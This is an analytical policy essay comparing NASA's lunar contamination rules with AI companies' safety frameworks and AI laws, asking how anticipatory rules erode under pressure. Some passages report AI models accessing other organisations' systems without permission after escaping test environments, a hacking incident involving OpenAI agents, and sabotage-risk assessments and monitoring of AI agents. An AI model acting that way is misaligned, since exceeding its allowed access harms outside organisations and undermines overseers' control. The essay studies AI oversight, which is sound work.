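The Office of Planetary Protection had recently moved from NASA's science directorate to its safety organisation and had a new planetary protection officer. In the report NASA published, the Board praised these changes for increasing "communication, clarity, and responsiveness to community needs and concerns". A more responsive office might well be more willing to relax a rule that people complained about.

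However, moving the Office does not explain much about why the rules were relaxed, because the move could just as easily have made them stricter. The 2018 National Academies committee had supported it partly because the Office would be more independent of the missions it supervised.

The planetary protection office's move and its new officer are also hard to credit as the cause. Either should have affected the rules for every world, but the 2020 directives covered only the Moon and Mars, the two destinations for crews.

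Reorganisation is more useful for explaining who makes decisions. The 2018 committee found that the European Space Agency reduced conflicts of interest by having different people formulate policy, set requirements and carry them out, and by giving project managers more authority. It urged NASA to consider adopting parts of this system, according to the National Academies. In September 2021, NASA gave its mission directorates the job of assigning categories, subject to the planetary protection officer's agreement. This resembles the European approach in some ways, but that does not show NASA copied it.

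In the same document, NASA restored most of the lunar requirements it had removed. The people running missions gained influence over categories while the rules became stricter, which suggests that the agency's organisation did not determine the content of its rules.

### Policy drift

The effect of a rule can also change while its wording stays the same, which political scientists call policy drift. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) gives the example of the US minimum wage, which buys less as prices rise unless Congress increases it. People who want a lower minimum wage can therefore reduce its real value by blocking increases.

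Hacker and colleagues describe drift as the result of people deliberately keeping a rule unchanged. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) points out that drift can happen without anyone blocking an update, since policymakers may lack enough support for one or have other priorities. This explanation fits the Moon better, because there is no sign that anyone set out to keep the lunar rules outdated.

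Drift helps explain the complaint that led to the Board, but it cannot explain the July 2020 directive, because NASA openly rewrote the rule. The complaint came from the NASA Advisory Council, which had argued that COSPAR's rules were becoming obsolete because they did not properly account for human and private missions. On this view, the same rules had become more burdensome as missions changed. That was plausible for crewed missions to Mars, which would find it very hard to meet limits designed for robots, but much less plausible for a robotic lunar lander, whose inventory was about as easy to fill in as it had been in 2008.

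For the Moon, the more worrying kind of drift makes the rule less protective, so that contamination could increase even if every mission complied. An inventory may have been adequate when landings were rare, but it doesn't reduce exhaust as vehicles become larger and land more often. Operators may also crash more orbiters, which need no inventory, and more companies may fly without NASA's involvement.

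Galvin and Hacker give a similar example from ordinary regulation, where an agency becomes less able to enforce its rules because it doesn't add inspectors as fast as the activity they inspect grows. This would not count as erosion, because nobody has repealed a duty or granted an exemption, but the public still gets less protection than the rules' drafters intended.

According to Galvin and Hacker, drift is more likely when many people can block a change and when a rule has no strong provision for automatic updates. NASA's expiry dates are meant to prompt a review, but they work only if someone acts on them. NPR 8715.24 reached its expiry date in September 2026 without a replacement. Galvin and Hacker also argue that people who lose from drift often turn to workarounds, because the old rule is still in place. The Office of Planetary Protection has done something similar by handling reports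 for crewed Artemis missions without a formal rule for them.

### Predictions from one case

The lunar case suggests four predictions about what happens to anticipatory rules when people have strong reasons to relax them. All four are based on this one case, and some rest on a single decision within it.

One prediction is that rules requiring missions to record possible contaminants last longer than rules limiting them. The Moon's early cleaning requirements and quarantine ended long ago, but most of the organic inventory came back after NASA cut it. COSPAR kept the inventory in 2021 without adopting protected areas or restrictions on crashes. A plausible reason is that recording does not stop anyone from flying, so few people have much to gain by opposing it. The evidence is mixed. The July 2020 directive did remove recording rules, and the Moon had had no limits for decades, so the recording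 rules had none to outlast. An agency would refute the prediction if it kept its limits but abolished its recording rules. NASA would do this if it applied the probability limit in the 2026 directive, which Cowing reproduced, to Mars landers but stopped requiring their organic inventories.

Another explanation is that agencies narrow a rule before they repeal it. NASA exempted about 99% of the lunar surface and kept some duties for the rest, which was easier to defend than outright repeal. The Board suggested similar steps elsewhere. It proposed separate zones on Mars for human exploration and for the search for life, and it wanted NASA to be able to exempt individual asteroids and comets because scientists would have many similar ones left to study. COSPAR still requires an inventory at the lunar poles, so it is not yet known whether repeal will follow. This explanation would be wrong if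 agencies usually abolished such rules in one step, or if narrowed rules were no more likely to disappear than others.

If deadlines explain the change, they should also lead agencies to decide before the evidence is ready. NASA had a landing planned for 2024 and issued its lunar directive before the relevant study. COSPAR waited for published research on the icy worlds, where no crew was due to land. But these are only two decisions by different organisations, and COSPAR may simply be more cautious. A better test would compare decisions within one agency. If NASA acted ahead of its studies just as often when it had no mission to prepare for, the deadline would not be the cause.

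Finally, an outside body should slow or reverse cuts. NASA's directive lasted only until COSPAR agreed on a new rule, and the rule NASA returned to was considerably stricter. COSPAR has no legal power over NASA, but according to the National Academies, every spacefaring nation has declared that it will follow COSPAR's guidance. An agency that departs from that guidance for long may therefore find joint missions harder to arrange.

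This prediction has two weaknesses. NASA had always described its directive as temporary, so it might have restored some duties anyway. COSPAR also relaxed the lunar rule itself in 2021, and its panel's terms of reference state that its policies "should enable the exploration and use of the solar system, not prohibit it". The prediction would be wrong if NASA adopted lighter rules than COSPAR's after the 2026 review and kept them for years without losing partners, or if COSPAR routinely copied NASA's cuts without supporting evidence.

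## Safety thresholds that AI developers set for themselves

Several AI developers publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties safeguards to thresholds of dangerous capability in their models. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The companies have since tightened some parts of these policies and loosened others. The biggest loosening came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic took on more reporting at the same time, which fits the lunar pattern, where recording duties outlasted limits. The other predictions drawn from the lunar case fit the companies' changes less well.

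### How far the comparison holds

Like NASA, AI developers write the rules for their own projects, so the people who must follow a rule can also change it. Like NASA's, their rules are also anticipatory, since no AI system has caused a catastrophe as large as the ones they address.

The stakes are very different for lunar contamination and AI. If the lunar rules are too lax, scientists may lose a record of early chemistry. One threshold in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 concerns models that could help a team develop weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

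AI developers also get earlier warnings than teams sending missions to the Moon, where contamination may go unnoticed until someone analyses the ice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A company can learn from small failures like this before a large one happens.

AI companies also face more direct competition than NASA does. NASA loses little if another space agency keeps a lighter inventory, but an AI company that delays a model may lose customers to a rival within weeks. According to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of Anthropic's share-offering documents in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company has made AI-driven AI research its core business plan and warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. One of Anthropic's thresholds is therefore meant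 to detect something the company is trying hard to achieve.

The lunar inventory never stopped anyone from flying, whereas a promise to pause could cost an AI developer a great deal of money. Thresholds also become more demanding even if their wording stays the same, because models improve every few months and come closer to them. The AI frameworks are therefore a harder test of whether a rule written in advance survives once it starts to constrain the people it applies to.

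### What the companies changed

Anthropic's original policy was the most explicit about stopping. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up. OpenAI (2023) scored models from low to critical in four risk areas and allowed release only if the score after safeguards was medium or lower. Google DeepMind's first policy set "critical capability levels" but described most of its evaluations and safeguards as aims.

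The table lists the main revisions since then. The companies gave the reasons shown, and each label describes how a change compares with the text it replaced.

| Company and date | Change | Direction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Interval between evaluations extended from three months to six | Looser | Avoids rushed, lower-quality testing |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | New threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes | Stricter | Clarifies which capabilities need stronger safeguards |
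| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser | Described only as a minor revision |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No promise to pause; strongest safeguards become industry recommendations | Looser | A pause by one company could make the world less safe |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Regular Risk Reports and public safety roadmaps | Stricter | More transparency and accountability |
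| Anthropic, April 2026 | AI research threshold refers to the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity | Reworded | Readers found the old wording unclear |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | A company trust can request outside review and approve the reviewers | Stricter | None given |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion removed from the tracked risks | Looser | Does not meet the criteria for severe harm |
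| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Medium" risk limit replaced by safeguards for "High" capability | Reworded | Clearer operational guidance |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Requirements may change if a rival releases a risky system without comparable safeguards | Looser | The rival's release may already have changed the risk |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Separate framework covering incident and model reporting | Stricter | New legal requirements |
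| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Adoption of safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | Looser | Some safeguards do little good unless the whole industry applies them |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | New threshold for harmful manipulation | Stricter | Builds on its research into manipulation |

One row matters far more than the rest, so counting the rows in each direction would mean little. Until February 2026, Anthropic could deploy a model that had crossed a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place and reassessing it. Anthropic now separates the plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

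Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Firstpost, the company also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. This is a serious argument about whether a pause by one company would work, but it is not evidence that AI models are less dangerous than Anthropic thought in 2023, so dropping the promise counts as erosion. Anthropic also conceded that the scenario of one developer pausing while others race ahead "has not yet arisen".

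Earlier versions also gave Anthropic a way to drop its commitments. The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the company had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the post replied that Anthropic staff had never described the policy as conditional in this way, and called the change "massive".

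Both have a point, but the critic's matters more in practice. The old policy bound Anthropic until it rewrote the text. Under the new one, Anthropic commits to following the industry recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The stronger duties therefore lapse whenever Anthropic is unsure what its rivals are doing, which will probably be most of the time.

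OpenAI's rewrite is harder to classify. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium risk", and would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate protections. This may be a smaller loosening than it sounds, because the old score measured the risk left after safeguards, while "High" in the new text describes what a model can do. A very capable model with strong safeguards could have passed under either version.

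OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which compares the new framework with the old one, found the new one better organised and much better on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. But it also found that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

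OpenAI's clause on rivals includes some protections. Before adjusting its requirements, the company promises to confirm that the risk has really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A public announcement would at least give outsiders a chance to object.

OpenAI's removal of persuasion is the clearest case of a company dropping a whole hazard. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the problem through its terms of service, for example by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz disputed this, noting that the original Critical threshold had described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation.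 That two competitors moved in opposite directions on much the same hazard shows that competition does not always weaken these rules, and suggests that neither change rested on settled science.

### Safeguards adopted early

On three occasions, a developer was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold and treated it exactly or almost as if it had. NASA did the opposite in its lunar directive, relaxing the rule even though it admitted that it did not know how contamination spreads.

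In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its "ASL-3" protections, a stricter set of security measures and filters against misuse. It had not determined that the model had passed the weapons threshold that required these protections, but it activated them because it could no longer rule this out. Eight days earlier, it had made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against sophisticated insiders.

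In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had left its bioweapon classifiers off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). No one could have discovered this compliance failure by reading the policy.

In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. Anthropic's policy required an account of such risks only for models that had crossed a certain AI research threshold, and the company had decided that this model had not. But it explained in its log of policy changes that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like, so it had committed to writing these reports without waiting until a model had definitely crossed it. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks after publishing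 the report.

OpenAI's case is the strongest because the company stopped some work. On 6 August 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. Critical is the higher of OpenAI's two thresholds and includes the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published the next day, announced isolated testing environments, stronger protection for the model's files and monitoring of all Astra agents. OpenAI also paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new security controls.

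OpenAI continued developing the model and chose the controls itself. Still, it acted on preliminary tests within days, even though delay is expensive in its market. That would be hard to explain with a theory that predicts steady erosion.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic would reach its threshold for automated AI research in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. In the second, the pace of AI progress doubles, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and progress seems likely to accelerate even more if the trend continues.

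Doubling the pace is a demanding test because progress compounds. In the policy's example, computing power triples and algorithms improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. To double that pace, Anthropic would have to make two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling its researchers' productivity would probably not be enough, because twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

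Anthropic has also changed the baseline. In February 2026, it compared the pace of AI progress with the pace from 2018 to 2024. By July, it was using both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended rate it had seen without such help. It was fairly confident that a speed-up in 2025 had other causes, so that faster period may now count towards the baseline. The newer baseline isolates the effect of AI better, but it also means the pace will take longer to double and meet the threshold.

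Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered its models as of 15 July. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

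METR, which had access to the private version, worked out a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In METR's view, "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 means about a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

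On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated from more recent data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also estimated that AI probably caused most of the increase. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic's public wording was arithmetically defensible, but it made the threshold look further away than the company's own figures did.

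Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, in an amendment to the prospectus for its share offering. It based this on its overall pace of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The day before, it had stated that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns where the research is heading.

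Benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for proof would act late. Anthropic admitted on 2 November that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. The policy allows for this delay because its wording, "observe or expect", lets Anthropic meet the threshold when it only expects a doubling, which is sensible for an early warning.

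Expectations are harder for outsiders to check, however. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR had seen forecasts for a future model, but Anthropic had them redacted, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

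Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to slow down. Its plan is to:

- pursue ambitious security research;
- log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats;
- assess its models' behaviour systematically;
- improve its own testing for ways around its safeguards;
- publish the results, with outside review.

Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April. The industry recommendations go much further, calling for a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has not committed to making that argument if its rivals do not.

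Anthropic may have found it easier to announce that it had met the threshold because it only had to watch and report afterward. Under the original policy, the announcement could have forced it to stop training if its safeguards were not ready, which would have given it a strong reason to keep concluding that the threshold had not quite been reached. The weaker rule may therefore have made the company more candid, though the announcement also had weaker consequences.

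### Testing the lunar predictions

The prediction that duties to keep records outlast limits holds, mainly because of Anthropic, which gave up its promise to pause and took on Risk Reports, roadmaps and outside review. This is a better test than the Moon offered, because the limit Anthropic dropped might have been very expensive to keep. The records also have some value, as Anthropic disclosed the gap in its bioweapon filters in a Risk Report. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that they revealed a lot that the company did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. OpenAI is a partial exception because it has kept a real limit and acted on it with Astra.

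The repeals by OpenAI and Anthropic do not fit the expectation that rules narrow before they disappear. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in a single revision. Anthropic had made its policy more flexible over the years, and by 2025 the wording left some room for interim measures when full safeguards were not ready, but it dropped the promise to pause in one step. Its clearest earlier narrowing, the exclusion of sophisticated insiders, concerned a different duty. Two repeals are a small sample, and perhaps narrowing suits the Moon because rules there can be relaxed one area at a time, while a promise to pause is harder to divide.

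These cases do not show whether deadlines lead companies to decide before the evidence is ready. OpenAI published its rewrite the day before it released o3, and Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, but these companies release models so often that almost any revision will fall close to a launch. The employee who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite had been pushing for it for about a year, which does not suggest a rush to meet one date. Developers also made stricter decisions before the evidence was ready, with ASL-3 and Astra. A fair test would need internal records showing what each company was waiting to learn when it changed a rule.

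The prediction that an outside body slows or reverses cuts also can't be tested here, because AI companies have no equivalent of COSPAR, whose international standard NASA could return to after relaxing its lunar rules. METR can criticise a company's reasoning, but it sets no common standard. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Associated Press) that METR takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

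Outside review has at least improved what Anthropic reports. METR (2026) found in May that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. The terms of review have also improved. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of a lighter review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it made no redactions. For the November review, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether it had. But METR's influence on the threshold declaration is uncertain, because Anthropic warned on 2 November, before METR published, that it might "imminently meet" the threshold, but had probably seen METR's draft by then.

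No outside reviewer has persuaded Anthropic to restore the promise to pause. OpenAI has come closest to a reversal. It dropped persuasion as a risk category in 2025, then covered harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that it wrote the document to show how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, so the pressure came from legislators.

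## AI laws and consensus standards under commercial and political pressure

Governments have had more trouble weakening AI laws than companies have had weakening their own policies, but the threat of fines has not protected every rule. In July 2026, the European Union postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems by 12 or 16 months, days before the first would have applied. It did not change its requirements for developers of general-purpose models. California passed a disclosure law after its governor vetoed a stricter bill, and the White House chose a voluntary accord over regulation.

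| Rule | What it demands | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on high-risk systems | Limits conduct: no sale until a system meets the requirements | Delayed, and narrowed in places | Late standards, heavier burden than expected |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Mostly disclosure; risk controls for the most capable models | Kept on schedule | None needed |
| EU ban on AI for sexual images without consent and child abuse material | Limits conduct | Added | Spread of such tools |
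| EU duty on staff AI literacy | Training | Softened | Burden on smaller companies |
| California's SB 53 | Mostly disclosure | Added | Experts' call for transparency |
| US order of 2023 on safety tests | Disclosure to government | Cut | Obstacle to innovation |
| White House Accord of 2026 | Voluntary controls and audits | Added | Public confidence in the technology |

### The EU's high-risk systems

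The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its requirements were due to take effect in stages. Under the Act, high-risk systems include tools that help decide who gets a job, a school place or a loan, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must manage its risks, check the quality of its data and make human oversight possible.

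The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable. The law firm Cooley compares the old and new dates:

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
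| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The Omnibus is final law. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main deadline it moved.

Legislators justified the delay by saying that the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise compliance were both behind schedule. These reasons are reasonable, but the delay still counts as erosion because legislators cited no evidence that high-risk systems had become less dangerous.

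They also wrote that they were not reducing the level of protection, which is hard to reconcile with how the AI Act treats older products. A system already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that this exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. If a company launches a tool for ranking job applicants in November 2027, it can now keep selling unchanged copies for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the original timetable, the tool would have had to comply from its first sale.

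A postponement can permanently exempt products launched during the delay. Software changes often, so many of these products may lose the exemption, depending on what regulators count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The Omnibus also narrowed some duties. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. AI that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Machinery has moved out of the Act's direct high-risk rules, but the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery law by August 2028. If it does, this change will be closer to a transfer of requirements than a cut.

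This is roughly the narrowing one would expect from the lunar case, with no repeal so far. The Commission had also proposed loosening a record-keeping rule, so that companies that judge their own systems exempt from the high-risk rules would no longer have to list them in a public EU database. According to Cooley, the Parliament and the Council of member states rejected this and simplified the registration form instead.

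The new ban counts against the idea that only recording duties do well. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not market AI systems designed to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. But people had already suffered this harm on a large scale, so the ban is weak evidence of how anticipatory rules fare.

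### Late technical standards

The closest European counterparts to COSPAR are CEN and CENELEC, two private standards bodies whose expert committees work by consensus. Their standards are voluntary, but following one can have legal effect. The European Commission told the EU's Ombudsman that once it has reviewed a standard and published a reference to it, authorities presume that a company following the standard complies with the matching part of the law. Without a standard, a company must work out what "appropriate" data checks or human oversight would satisfy a regulator.

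The Commission first requested AI standards in 2023. Euronews (2025) reported in April that the standards bodies expected some of the work to continue into 2026. Smith, who writes about AI standardisation, attributes the delay to the complexity of the task, the need for an unusually large and diverse committee to agree, and legal requirements that no existing international standard covered.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out emergency measures that the two bodies took in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in its public consultation, the bodies would skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next edition. They might therefore publish a standard with a flaw that a reviewer had already found. This fits the prediction that deadlines push organisations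 to decide before they are ready, though the bodies kept the public consultation.

The first standard written for the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, came out in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, gives 14 October as the date it takes legal effect, more than two months after the original deadline for high-risk systems. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists another 35 documents that the committee is still developing, although not all are needed for compliance.

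The draft standard on risk management is one of the most important. Germany's standards body, DIN, notes that the draft requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Like the developers' own safety frameworks, it lets each company decide how much risk is too much, but under the standard regulators can demand to see the criteria.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the committee's work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, but the Commission replied that it held no documents showing them. The Commission has seven observers on the committee, who may advise on the law but do not draft the standards. Consumers have had some say through the European consumer group ANEC, which contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according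 to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

There is no good evidence that companies slowed the standards down on purpose. Still, the arrangement gives companies that dislike the duties little reason to hurry, because they gain from every month the committee takes. The European Commission's original proposal would have strengthened that incentive by linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other guidance, but legislators sensibly chose fixed dates.

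An outside body can slow the weakening of a rule only if it has finished its own work. COSPAR gave NASA a stricter lunar rule to return to, but CEN and CENELEC were late with their standards for the EU AI Act, and that delay became the main argument for postponing the law.

### Why the general-purpose duties survived

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many kinds of task. Their developers must document how they built and tested a model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Most of these duties involve disclosure, but the duty to reduce risk goes further.

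In July 2025, more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause on the duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. That month, a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. But in November the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties as part of a wider package of digital reforms, to which more than 100 civil-society groups and trade unions had objected. Cooley reports that member states had also raised concerns about the timetable.

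The companies therefore got much of what they wanted on high-risk systems, but the Omnibus neither suspended nor deferred the duties for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Steptoe. Older models had a grace period from the start. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2025).

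The lunar prediction that recording duties outlast limits could explain this split, but so could at least three other differences:

- Independent experts had finished a code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, weeks before the duties began, so developers had guidance that makers of high-risk systems lacked.
- The duties on general-purpose models fall on far fewer companies, most of them large and many of them American. The high-risk duties would have reached thousands of European businesses.
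- The general-purpose duties already applied when the Commission proposed the Omnibus, and it is easier to postpone a duty than to withdraw one that companies are already meeting.

The availability of guidance is probably the most important difference, since it is the one legislators emphasised. The recording explanation may still be right, but this case is weak evidence for it.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

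The Omnibus also strengthened enforcement. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, now has sole authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own model. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records and question staff. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that would be up to €5 million a day. NASA has never had comparable powers over a lunar operator.

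### California's SB 53 and federal override

California's legislature first tried to limit what AI developers could do with SB 1047, a bill it passed in 2024. The bill would have required developers of very large models to be able to shut them down, and barred the release of any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it targeted the largest models regardless of how people used them and was not based on enough empirical evidence.

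A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. Since January 2026, it has required developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish and follow a safety framework. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious risks.

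SB 53 does not specify how safe a model has to be. A company can loosen its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. The law prohibits a company from quietly ignoring a promise that is still in its framework.

The penalties are modest, at up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group and far less for the leading developers. By comparison, a European company with annual revenue of €500 million could be fined €15 million.

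The two bills fit the pattern in which recording requirements do better than limits, but only as evidence of which kind of rule politicians were willing to adopt. Because SB 1047 never became law, we can't tell from them which kind lasts longer.

Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to override state laws like SB 53:

- In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the measure that July by 99 votes to 1.
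- In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- In 2026, the White House proposed that Congress override state laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies based on a copy from July, lists the proposal as not enacted.

In May 2026, David Sacks, an investor who had advised Trump on AI, argued for overriding state AI laws. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) quotes him as saying that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America" and calling to clear away hurdles from state legislatures. A company operating nationwide has a legitimate interest in facing one set of rules rather than 50, but overriding state laws without an equivalent federal law would leave it with almost no rules to follow.

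President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The revocation is the clearest counterexample to two of the predictions drawn from the lunar case, because the rule only required disclosure and nobody narrowed it first.

The government later restored some review in a weaker form. An order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework under which federal agencies examine frontier models. In a September letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition objected that the framework was confidential and asked the president to release it. Developers may well be giving the government useful information, but outsiders cannot tell what the companies agreed to or whether they are complying.

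### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of several leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: each company would monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed.

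At least part of the Accord responds to observed events. It calls on companies to make sure their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. Before the Accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar failures.

The original text had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists those that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted in December:

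- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Some of these commitments require less than they appear to. A company can meet the December deadline just by hiring an auditor, since there is no deadline for finishing an audit. It only has to "aim" to hold the board meeting. The minimum standards are internal, so they could differ across the six companies. But the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could make the Accord more like COSPAR's policy over time.

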